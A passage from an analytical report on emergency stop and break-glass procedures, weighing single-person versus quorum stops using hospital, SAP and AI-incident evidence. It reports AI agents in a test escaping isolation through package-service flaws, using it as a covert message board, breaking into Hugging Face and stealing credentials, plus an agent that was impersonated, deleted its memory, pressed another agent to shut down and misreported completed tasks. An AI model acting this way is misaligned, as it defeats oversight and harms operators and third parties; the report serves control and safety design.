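These figures are rough. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and when Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, he corrected five. The 80% figure also includes harms that were over too quickly for any keyholder to intervene, even one acting alone. One was a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla's Autopilot system failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

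Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever someone can halt it, and an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure layer, which includes cloud providers. This would add keyholders outside the developer, which would be useful if an agent had spread beyond the developer's own servers, where the developer's switch may not reach. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that anyone shutting it down would first have to find all of it. The proposal fits the argument for stop-only authority, because a cloud provider can turn off a server without gaining the power to alter the model running on it. But each provider could stop only the activity on its own systems, and somebody would still have to tell the others.

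### Keeping the override out of the agents' reach

Besides rogue insiders, thieves, coercers and careless colleagues, a break-glass procedure may have to guard against the AI agent itself, which may have its own credentials and may use them to avoid being stopped. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that gives agents no lasting credentials for changing the computer systems they work on.

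In one example, a company asks an agent to open a port in a firewall so a new service can receive traffic. The agent can only propose the change. An admission gate checks the proposal against company policy and issues a signed certificate describing exactly what it has approved. The agent's software then presents the certificate to the broker, a separate program through which agents must make all changes. If every check succeeds, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that one operation on that one firewall, makes the change and records the result.

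The broker's decision, V, is a chain of conditions that must all be true:

V = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ scope

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the broker refuses if any condition fails. The certificate must have a genuine signature, match the request, be within its validity period and reflect the current policy. It must not have been revoked, the firewall's surroundings must not have changed too much since the approval, and the certificate must not have been used before. The target system must also be able to enforce the limits on the credential.

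The revocation check could serve as an emergency stop. Each certificate carries the revocation number that was current when the gate issued it, and the broker accepts the certificate only if the number hasn't changed. If an operator raises the number from 41 to 42, every unused certificate issued under 41 immediately becomes invalid. The power to raise the number therefore lets someone block all the agents' pending changes without letting them make any. This is very close to stop-only authority, and an operator could reasonably give it to one person.

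The stop would be short unless the operator also closed the admission gate, because the agents could resubmit their proposals and receive certificates numbered 42. It would not undo changes the broker had already made, or prevent an agent from doing harm by means that don't pass through the broker. An attacker could also stop the agents without any credential by cutting the broker's connection to the revocation service, because the broker refuses everything while that connection is down. He and Yu accept this because a broker that carried on without the service might act on revoked certificates.

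The design keeps people's break-glass identities off the agents' path, with separate authentication, authorisation and audit. He and Yu don't assume that administrators are trustworthy, and mention that one might attempt a malicious emergency override. But their guarantee that changes happen only through the broker applies to the agents' path, so it doesn't protect against a person who misuses an emergency credential. An operator could add any of the three positions to this design, requiring one person, two people or a number that depends on the action. The design's own rule is that an agent must never be a keyholder.

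An operator would have to keep the emergency login, the alert channel and the stop switch on systems that the agents cannot change. An agent that administers the company's login service could reset the approvers' credentials and vote in their place, as a dishonest administrator could have done in AWS's approval service. A stop-only credential would be of no use to an agent trying to keep running, but the agent would gain a great deal by disabling it or by blocking the alert to the person who holds it.

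## How much time multi-party approval costs in an emergency

The time between a failure and a stop has four parts. Detection lasts until somebody notices the failure or an alarm goes off, decision until a person concludes that the system should stop, approval until enough other people agree, and execution until the system has halted. A break-glass procedure shortens only approval. It doesn't make the alarm go off sooner, help an engineer decide whether to stop the system, or locate every server the system is running on.

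Suppose approval takes ten minutes and shutting the system down takes five. If the alarm takes three hours to go off and the engineer needs 20 minutes to decide, the whole process takes 215 minutes, and removing approval saves less than 5% of that time. If the alarm goes off at once and the engineer decides in two minutes, the process takes 17 minutes, and removing approval saves about 59%.

The stages can also overlap if a company pages the keyholders when it pages the engineer, instead of waiting for the engineer to decide. If the engineer needs 20 minutes to decide and the keyholders need 10 to join the call, their approval adds only the time they take to vote, since they have already heard most of the evidence. This is the easiest way to make a quorum faster, and it gives nobody any new power.

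### Eleven days in July

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. They found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they also used it to leave messages for one another.

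OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the times of many of the events in Coordinated Universal Time. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, after OpenAI had closed an earlier route. At 04:38 on 11 July, they made a Hugging Face server disclose its credentials, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only at 12:03 on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

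| Interval | Stage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access regained to alarm | Detection | 11 days 12 hours |
| Alarm to first runs stopped | Decision, and any approval | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First runs stopped to last known copy of the model family shut down | Execution, and further decisions | About 10 days |

Detection took days, while approval can account for at most the 5 hours and 34 minutes in the second row, which is 2% of the time from internet access to the first stop. An instant stop at 12:03 on 19 July would still have come six days too late to protect Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

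Those five and a half hours did matter to OpenAI, though. At 14:43, agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud service. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Stopping the runs within half an hour of the alarm would probably have prevented all three.

A break-glass procedure would have helped only if the responders were waiting for approval in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't say how long they spent on approval, or whether they needed any. The alarm concerned unusual calls from accounts linked to Artifactory, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym only later. This suggests that the responders spent much of the time identifying the source of the calls. Even someone who could stop ExploitGym immediately would have had no good reason to do so until they knew it was the source.

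Execution was slow as well. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July. It then found one more copy, which handled little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. Part of the delay came from new decisions, since OpenAI first set out to stop one test and later a whole family of models. But finding the last copy late was a problem with execution. Keyholders can stop only the copies connected to the emergency stop, so the operator needs an up-to-date list of every running copy.

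METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that a large share of the agents stopped together during the attack, at about 01:30 on 12 July. There was no known order to stop them. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning during visits to OpenAI. It had identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs unexpectedly, but it doesn't know what, so the largest interruption to the attack may have been an accident.

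It is harder to say where Hugging Face lost time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on Saturday 11 July and most of the delay in the later stages. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which fits better with a slow detection over the weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day. Requiring one keyholder's approval instead of two would not help if both were asleep on a Saturday night.

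When Hugging Face investigated its attack, it first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. It advises others to test such a model before they need it. If a company must read thousands of log entries before it can judge an alarm, this preparation could save more time than changing the approval rule.

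### Earlier warnings, and a restart

OpenAI had at least two earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open network connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

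Detection worked in June, but the people responding then made the mistake of not stopping the system. A break-glass procedure doesn't help when people have decided not to use it. A second reviewer might have helped by asking why agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages. Companies usually require several people to agree to a stop. They could also require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a serious alert and leaves the system running, which would not delay a stop.

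The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made the service fail. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI's staff could therefore move quickly once they had recognised a break-in.

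OpenAI may then have restarted its experiments too quickly. According to METR, it approved the restart on 7 July, and the first runs METR examined began at about 21:00. Agents were back on the internet roughly three hours later. The leaders handling the incident had not realized that the agents were communicating with one another, even though the team in May and the responders in June had both seen signs of it.

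This is good evidence for making a restart harder to approve than a stop. If OpenAI had required that, for each earlier alert, someone who had worked on it approve the restart, one of them might have mentioned the message board. Waiting another day would have delayed some research, but it might have prevented the attack. However, the agents had already learned during training to look for such channels and could have found another flaw.

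### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes changes to the first two stages. The company now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning during tests and to page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. This monitoring did not cover the ExploitGym runs in July. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring methods.

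For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. They no longer have to prove that the danger is real before pausing it. On 19 July this rule would have brought the first stop forward by about five hours, provided the alarm had counted as severe and the responders had known what to pause.

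The rule also changes how much time a quorum adds. If the alert pages five keyholders along with the responder, they have half an hour to join the call. If each has an 80% chance of answering, as assumed earlier, at least three of the five would be available within the first ten minutes in 94% of emergencies. Requiring three approvals would then add very little time to most stops. The operator would still need a rule for the remaining cases, and the one most consistent with OpenAI's policy would let the responder pause the activity alone when the half-hour ends.

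The policy depends heavily on who decides which alerts are severe. The port sweep on 27 June was real, so a strict reading of the policy would have required a pause. But staff who thought the run could safely continue might have given the alert a lower rating, and then the 30-minute limit would not have applied. OpenAI is developing a scale that sets responses to particular behaviours, such as getting round a security boundary. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

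Half an hour is still a long time for software that acts every few seconds. OpenAI aims eventually to have severe problems trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove both the decision and the approval. A false alarm would then stop the system before anyone could question it, so automatic shutdown makes sense first for internal tests, where a needless pause delays some research but doesn't interrupt service to customers.

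### When nobody needs permission and nobody acts

Approval caused no delay in the escalator death at Davis Station in Somerville, because any rider was allowed to press the stop button, so a break-glass procedure couldn't have stopped the escalator sooner. Braddish's *Escalator accident* reports that more than a dozen people walked past the trapped man. Particle.news' *Video Shows More Than 20-Minute Delay Before Escalator Was Stopped* reports that the escalator kept running until about 5:21 a.m.

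People whose job includes stopping the machine can be much quicker. At a station in Washington, a passenger with a pushcart fell backwards on an escalator, and the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report from the rail system's safety regulator. The manager knew where the control was and whose responsibility it was to use it, while a rider on the way to work at five in the morning may not have known either.

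The Boston transit authority, the MBTA, responded to the death with announcements on station screens showing riders where to find the stop buttons, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In a later accident in June, passers-by stopped an escalator that had caught a person's loose clothing, and the person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that on 31 July a woman injured her hand after her clothing caught in an escalator at Davis Station, where a fellow rider pressed the stop button.

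These cases are too few to show that the announcements worked. News coverage of the death may have taught riders the same lesson. The rider who helped in July was also just ahead of the woman who fell, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), so the danger was easier to notice. The cases do show that permission to stop a machine is much less useful to people who don't know where the button is or don't think it's up to them to press it.

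An engineer who has to stop a valuable AI system alone is in a harder position than those riders. A needless escalator stop makes a few people walk, but needlessly stopping a large service can cost the company millions and put the engineer's name in the incident report. Stopping does obvious harm at once, when it is often still unclear how much harm waiting would do. Even if the stop prevents a disaster, colleagues may doubt that one would have happened.

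Removing the second approver can make this hesitation worse, because an engineer who needs a colleague's agreement also shares the responsibility with them and may decide faster as a result. A company can keep some of this benefit without requiring approval by paging a colleague with every severe alert and letting the engineer act before the colleague answers. The Australian guidance for doctors similarly recommends consulting a colleague where possible.

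However, hesitation doesn't favour quorums overall. Suppose each keyholder who answers is willing to order a stop only half the time, independently of the others. If each has an 80% chance of answering, the chance of a stop within ten minutes falls from 99.97% to about 92% when one keyholder is enough, and from 94% to about 32% when three must agree. In practice the keyholders would talk to one another, so one confident or doubtful colleague could sway the rest.

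Having many keyholders also creates a risk that each assumes another is dealing with the alarm. The operator can avoid this by naming one person on each shift who is expected to act, with the others as substitutes. That person needs a short written list of signs that justify a stop, regular practice in ordering one, and an advance promise from senior management that an honest mistake will not count against them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also helps, because an engineer who pauses a run when the time is up is following instructions and doesn't have to defend a personal judgement.

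### When the minutes saved are worth the risk

An operator can compare the time an override saves with the wrongful stops it adds. Let E be the number of emergencies a year, t the minutes the override saves in each, and h the harm done in each minute. Let w be the number of wrongful stops that the override adds each year, and C the cost of one. The override is worth having if

E × t × h > w × C

Suppose there are two emergencies a year, approval takes 20 minutes, and each minute of delay does $50,000 of harm. Letting one person act avoids 2 × 20 × $50,000, or $2 million, of harm a year. With five keyholders, the single-person rule adds a 4.9% yearly chance that an attacker can order a stop, as calculated earlier. If an attacker who can order a stop does so once, w is 0.049. The override is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful stop costs less than about $41 million, which is $2 million divided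 by 0.049.

The result changes a great deal when the assumptions do:

| Assumptions | Harm avoided per year | Added wrongful stops per year | Override pays if a wrongful stop costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval takes 20 minutes | $2 million | 0.049 | $41 million |
| Approval takes 2 minutes | $200,000 | 0.049 | $4.1 million |
| Approval usually takes 2 minutes, but 3 hours in 5.8% of emergencies | $1.2 million | 0.049 | $25 million |
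| Approval takes 20 minutes, and a lone keyholder makes one extra honest mistake every two years | $2 million | 0.549 | $3.6 million |

Cutting approval from 20 minutes to two removes nine-tenths of the benefit of an override. A company that can reliably gather its keyholders in two minutes therefore has much less reason to let one of them act alone. But occasional failures can greatly increase the average wait, as the third row shows. If the keyholders fail to assemble in one emergency out of seventeen and the company then waits three hours, the average wait is more than 12 minutes, even though the typical wait is two. An operator should measure the average across all its drills, including those in which nobody answered, because the few long waits cause most of the harm.

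The fourth row adds the mistakes a second person would have caught. One extra mistaken stop every two years lowers the break-even cost by more than 90%. Operators who think only about stolen credentials could therefore badly overestimate the value of a single-person override. Practice and a clear list of grounds for stopping would reduce these mistakes. A gentler first step, such as refusing new requests while the engineer checks the evidence, might also reduce them.

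Some systems can do so much harm per minute that even a short wait for approval is expensive. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute, after faulty software flooded the stock market with unintended orders. If a firm like this expected one such failure every ten years, saving two minutes of approval would be worth about $2 million a year, the same as in the first row of the table. But Knight's staff looked for the fault while the software kept trading, so stopping the software before diagnosing the fault would have saved more.

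The rule treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, which is rarely true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from running code in one small part of its systems to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A minute saved just before they gained that access would have prevented far more harm than one saved afterwards. The Beanstalk theft happened too fast for quicker approval to help.

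The value of t can be negative. If an engineer acting alone hesitates for five minutes longer than one who has a colleague on the line, and approval would have taken two minutes, the override makes every stop three minutes slower, while still allowing more wrongful stops. The operator can check for this in drills by timing the whole interval from the alarm to the halt, with and without the second approver.

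## Whether alerts and later review keep emergency access from being misused

When one person can override the controls alone, the alarm and the later review have to discourage misuse by themselves. Hospitals are the best place to check whether they do, because hospital staff override access controls every day and the computers record these overrides.

### What hospital logs show

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system that let staff go beyond their normal access rights. Staff did this so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered it an exception. They also concluded that nobody could realistically check the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or uninformative.

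*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access control in Norway with similar results. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of the system's users had done so. When that many people use an override, a reviewer learns almost nothing from seeing that someone used it.

Some of the reasons that Rostad and Edsberg read pointed to ordinary needs that the access rules should have covered, so the staff were not necessarily at fault. The Norwegian doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) concludes that hospitals should fit access to the way they deliver care. For example, a ward that asks a heart specialist for an opinion could grant access to the patient's chart in the same request. The specialist would then not need to break the glass, and the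 remaining overrides would be more likely to deserve attention.

São João hospital in Porto, the second largest in Portugal, kept logs before and after it introduced an override screen. Portuguese law allows only certain specialists to see genetic information, and the hospital's board and ethics committee decided which ones. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a window that explained the rule and the possible consequences. They could either give up or continue by choosing or typing a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) reports counts of what people outside the authorised group did. The last three rows of the table are derived from those counts.

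| Staff outside the authorised group | Before the screen (18 months) | With the screen (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports in the system | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Attempts to open one | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 842 | 3,071 |
| Successful attempts per month | 47 | 70 |
| Attempts per month for every 1,000 reports | 16 | 16 |
| Successful attempts per month for every 1,000 reports | 16 | 9 |

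Staff gave up in 45% of attempts after seeing the warning. They still opened more reports per month than before, but the system now held almost three times as many. Per report in the system, they tried about as often as before and succeeded a little over half as often. The warning therefore seems to have stopped staff from opening reports without making them less likely to try. These rates are rough because the hospital added reports throughout both periods.

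Giving up is also hard to interpret. In 93% of these cases, people closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline the report. Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some of them mistook the warning for an error or thought that closing the window would leave no trace. Some probably tried again a minute later. One of the three people who overrode the rule most often also gave up in about half of their attempts, year after year. Doctors who needed the report but were put off by the warning are counted together with curious colleagues who gave up, so the 45% includes an unknown number of cases in which giving up may have harmed patients.

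The reasons people gave were of little use to a reviewer. Staff could choose one of two preset reasons or write their own. They chose urgency in 40% of overrides, and in 27% they chose that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. The three people who used the override most repeated the same reasons for years. One chose urgency in 134 of 137 overrides. Another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. The third typed the same sentence, about having ordered the patient's test, 124 times.

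Somebody should have added the second person to the group if their claim was true, or stopped them if it was false. They were still making the claim in the last two years of the study, so it seems that nobody read the reasons or nobody acted on them. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether anyone was reviewing the overrides, and if so, who, when and how.

### Missing evidence on deterrence

The Porto figures show how people react to a warning. The effect of expecting a review is harder to measure, because a hospital would have to know how many overrides were improper, then compare staff who expected a review with similar staff who did not. None of these studies did that. Even the amount of misuse is uncertain. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) says misuse happens more often than people generally assume, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.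 Much of that evidence concerns film stars and politicians, whose charts a hospital is more likely to watch.

Denmark involves patients in the review. According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, a comparison of three national systems, patients receive a letter if a general practitioner or specialist who has no treatment relationship with them has opened their record. The Danish system infers these relationships from hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and referrals. Auditors also regularly check a random sample of the logs. They detect a small number of abuses each year, and a few are serious enough to lead to a sentence.

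A small number could mean that the letters and audits deter people, that few Danish doctors wanted to look, or that the system misses most abuses. The letter is still a good idea, because a patient usually knows at once whether they have ever met the doctor it names, while a privacy officer might need an hour to find out.

Simple arithmetic shows why the chance of discovery matters. Someone who weighs the risks has reason to behave only if

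p × L > G

where p is the chance that a reviewer discovers the misuse, L is what the discovery would cost the person, and G is what they gain from the misuse. If p is 2%, L has to be more than 50 times as large as G. If p is 80%, L needs to be only 1.25 times as large. Few people do this sum before looking up a neighbour's chart, but most probably have a rough idea of whether anyone checks. Their behaviour depends on the p they believe in, so a hospital that reads every override should tell its staff. Hixny's *User Audits* does something like this. Hixny, an American health-information exchange, states publicly that it reviews all emergency requests for patient information.

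### How many overrides a reviewer can check

Suppose a large hospital group has 10,000 overrides a month and 1% of them, or 100, are improper. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each override and recognises every improper one. The group could review a random 2% of overrides, only those that a software detector flags, or all of them. The detector catches 80% of the improper overrides and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones.

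| Method | Overrides checked per month | Improper ones found | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% sample | 200 | About 2 | 50 hours |
| Detector | 575 | 80 | 144 hours |
| Every override | 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 hours |

A 2% random sample misses about 98 of every hundred improper accesses. It is more likely to include people who misuse access repeatedly. Someone who improperly opens one chart a week has a 65% chance of appearing in the sample at least once in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²), compared with 2% for someone who looks once at a former partner's chart.

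The detector finds far more, but 495 of its 575 alerts concern doctors who did nothing wrong, so only 14% are real. Because honest overrides outnumber improper ones by 99 to 1, even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. A tired reviewer who has just cleared several colleagues may not look closely at the next alert, even if it is real.

Reducing false alerts would help more than catching more misuse. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of proper overrides instead of 5%, it would raise 179 alerts, and the share that were real would rise from 14% to 45%. If it caught 95% of improper overrides but still wrongly flagged 5% of proper ones, that share would rise only to 16%.

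Logs of all accesses, including ordinary ones, are much larger. The University of Michigan Health System collected over four million access records in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). In the paper's method, software looks for an ordinary explanation of each access, such as an appointment, and people examine only the accesses without one. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reports that Fabbri and LeFevre, who developed the method, could explain more than 94% of accesses. If 6% of Michigan's four million records remained unexplained, reviewers would still have 240,000 to check each week, which would take a hundred full-time people at one minute per record.

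An explanation for an access doesn't prove that the access was proper. A nurse who treats a neighbour on Monday might look up the neighbour's psychiatric history on Friday, and the Monday appointment would seem to explain that lookup too.

In 2014, Menon and colleagues tried another method, comparing each employee's behaviour with that of similar employees. They used past data from a single site and left out details such as the time of day and the employee's department or organisation. A more basic weakness is that comparison misses misuse shared by a whole group, such as a ward where all the nurses habitually look up celebrities. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* notes that a detector works less well if the examples it learns from are inaccurate. A hospital that has never properly reviewed its overrides has no accurate examples to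 train one on.

Stark and colleagues sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones, using a method that needs little data and no list of past offences. Hospital staff and outside experts checked the results by hand. The data protection officer now examines the questionable transactions instead of random samples, which is a better use of the officer's time whatever the true rate of misuse. But a questionable transaction is only a reason to ask the employee about it, and an employee who learns what the software classes as plausible can avoid being flagged.

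Reviewing every override takes little time when people rarely use them. If engineers use an emergency stop four times a year, two reviewers can each spend an eight-hour day on every use, for a total of 64 hours a year. They can read the full log, interview the engineer and check the stated reason against what was happening at the time. Because they review every use, they don't need a detector to pick out suspicious ones, so they have no false alerts to clear.

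Rare use makes review harder, because reviewers get little practice and four events are too few to reveal a pattern. A company that follows Microsoft's advice to test its emergency accounts every 90 days will also have at least four test sign-ins a year. A dishonest keyholder could misuse the account during one of these drills, when colleagues expect an alert and are ready to ignore it. The reviewer should therefore know beforehand when each drill will take place and what it will involve, and check afterwards that nothing else happened.

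### Firefighter accounts in business software

Large companies have a similar procedure for their accounting, payroll and purchasing software, much of which comes from the German company SAP. To prevent fraud, a company normally doesn't let the employee who adds a supplier also pay that supplier. But when something breaks at the end of the financial year, a support analyst may briefly need more access than any one employee should have. SAP's access-control product provides "firefighter" accounts for this.

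Each firefighter account has an owner, who decides in advance which analysts may use it. Suppose a faulty program is blocking supplier payments at eleven at night. The analyst logs in under her own name, selects the firefighter account, and enters a reason and the work she plans to do. She can usually start at once, because the owner's earlier decision means she needs no further approval. The software logs the programs she runs and the changes she makes. When she has finished, a controller compares the log with her stated reason and signs it off.

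This works well for identifying users. Unlike a shared password in a sealed envelope, it lets the company know which analyst was using a powerful account at any moment, even when several analysts share it.

The controller is the weaker part because a log may contain hundreds of steps in technical codes that a finance manager can't interpret, and signing it off takes only a few seconds. Auditors of SAP systems often complain that controllers sign logs late or leave them unread, though they rarely publish figures. Auditors can easily find missing signatures by checking the paperwork for a sample of sessions, but it is much harder to tell whether a controller who signed had read the log.

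A company could test this by occasionally including a harmless change that the stated reason doesn't explain, and checking whether the controller asks about it.

### Thieves have little to fear from a review

The prospect of a review deters people who have something to lose if they are caught. A thief using a stolen login has almost nothing to lose, so even certain detection wouldn't make the expected penalty larger than the gain from misuse. A review can still reveal the theft, which lets the company change the credential and repair what it can.

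An alert can do more if somebody acts on it before the harm is complete. The alert has to arrive, and people have to respond, in less time than the thief needs. A thief needs only seconds to read a medical record, so even an instant alert comes too late. Copying a large company's email takes longer, and an alert in the first hour could protect most of it.

The Microsoft breach that Bistolfi and colleagues cite shows that an intruder can go unnoticed for weeks on an account that nobody watches. Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old test account in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, roughly seven weeks later. The account lacked multi-factor authentication and had access to an application with elevated permissions, which the attackers used to create malicious applications and get into corporate mailboxes.

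A neglected emergency account could be just as exposed as that test account. But nobody should be using an emergency account on an ordinary day, so a company can treat every sign-in as suspicious without getting many false alerts. If somebody had received and investigated an alert on the first sign-in to the test account, Microsoft might have detected the intrusion near the start of those seven weeks.

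Publicly documented thefts of true emergency accounts seem to be rare, perhaps because companies guard these accounts well or because victims don't say what kind of account the thief used. As a result, there is little evidence of how quickly companies detect such thefts.

A prompt alert is not enough if the response is slow. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents created an administrator account hours after the alarm, so AI agents have already obtained and used credentials that nobody gave them. An agent has no job or medical licence to lose, so the threat of a later review can't be expected to restrain it as it restrains an employee. Developers can use a review's findings to train the next model, but this doesn't restrain the current one.

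### A stranger who told an AI agent to shut down

An impostor may not need to steal a credential if the system accepts a name as proof of identity. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. Each agent had a human owner and its own isolated virtual machine, where it could run commands, send email and edit the files that held its memory and instructions. People communicated with the agents mainly through the chat service Discord.

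A researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash repeatedly asked it for private information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash compared the account's permanent ID number with the earlier one, found that it was the same person, and refused again.

The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash obeyed an order to shut down the system, but their published screenshot shows it only starting to prepare the shutdown. On the researcher's orders, Ash also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records. The researcher was then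 able to change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

The experiment involved one agent, and several researchers failed to impersonate its owner before one succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. But it does show that a stop can be easy to misuse even when it gives no power over anything else, because a stranger who can reach the agent may be able to shut it down by posing as its owner.

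The deleted files included a record of whom Ash had dealt with, so a reviewer who relied on the agent's memory would have found nothing. In several of the case studies, agents also reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An operator who orders a stop should therefore check from outside that the system has halted, and keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

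Another of the experiments shows how hard it can be to identify the person responsible. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash then emailed an agent called Flux and tried to manipulate it into shutting down. A reviewer who read only the email would have blamed Ash. To find the person who wrote the instructions, the reviewer would have had to trace them back to the document.

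Shapira and colleagues suggest giving each agent its owner's permanent Discord number, so that it can recognise the owner in any channel. They acknowledge that this is only a partial remedy, and that recognising the owner is much harder across services that have no such number. A stop would be safer if it did not rely on the agent's judgement. The operator could put the switch on a separate control that requires a personal login, and teach the agent to refer anyone who asks for a shutdown to that control.

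### Making a later review effective

An operator can work out how many overrides its reviewers can examine each month by dividing the hours they have by the hours each review takes. A privacy officer with 40 hours a month who spends 15 minutes on each override can review 160. If staff use the override more often than that, the hospital can hire more reviewers, review only a sample or, better, reduce the number of overrides. Porto could have removed hundreds of overrides by deciding whether its three heaviest users belonged in the authorised group.

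Each use also has to be traceable to one person. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control in health care, requires authentication so that incident records show who actually had access. If the emergency credential is a shared key in a safe, the company needs a separate record of who opened the safe, and somebody other than the keyholder should keep that record. When an AI agent carries out the action, the record should also identify the person or document the agent's instructions came from.

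The reviewer must be independent of the person who used emergency access, which is easy to arrange for a junior doctor and much harder for a head of security. If the most senior people can break the glass, their reviewer should report to the board or work for an outside firm. A small company with three administrators who depend on one another's goodwill may need an outsider for every review. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find, such as by suspending a keyholder or correcting a bad access rule. Otherwise, people may keep giving the same false reason for access even after reviewers have noticed it.

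Someone using emergency access must not be able to suppress the alert. A Global Administrator can change many settings, possibly including the rule that reports the sign-in. The alert should therefore leave the system immediately and go to several people through a service that the emergency account can't control. An attacker might also disable the rule beforehand from another account, so any change to the rule should trigger a separate alert. A daily test message would also help, because if it didn't arrive, the recipients would know that the alerts had stopped working.

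Alerts about emergency access should also go to the person whose name is on the login. If an engineer's login is used to open the emergency account at three in the morning, with a believable reason, a reviewer may have no grounds for suspicion, but the engineer will know immediately whether she signed in. The alert should go to her phone as well as her work email, because someone who has stolen her login may also be reading her email.

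## What a wrongful stop costs

An engineer can learn from an alert that someone else is using her login, but by then the thief may have used it to stop a system, and losses will have begun. The case for letting one person order a stop depends on those losses being much smaller than the harm from an unanswered emergency. The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 gives some evidence of how large the losses are, and shows how hard it can be to decide whether a stop was wrongful.

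### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive cybersecurity.

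At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

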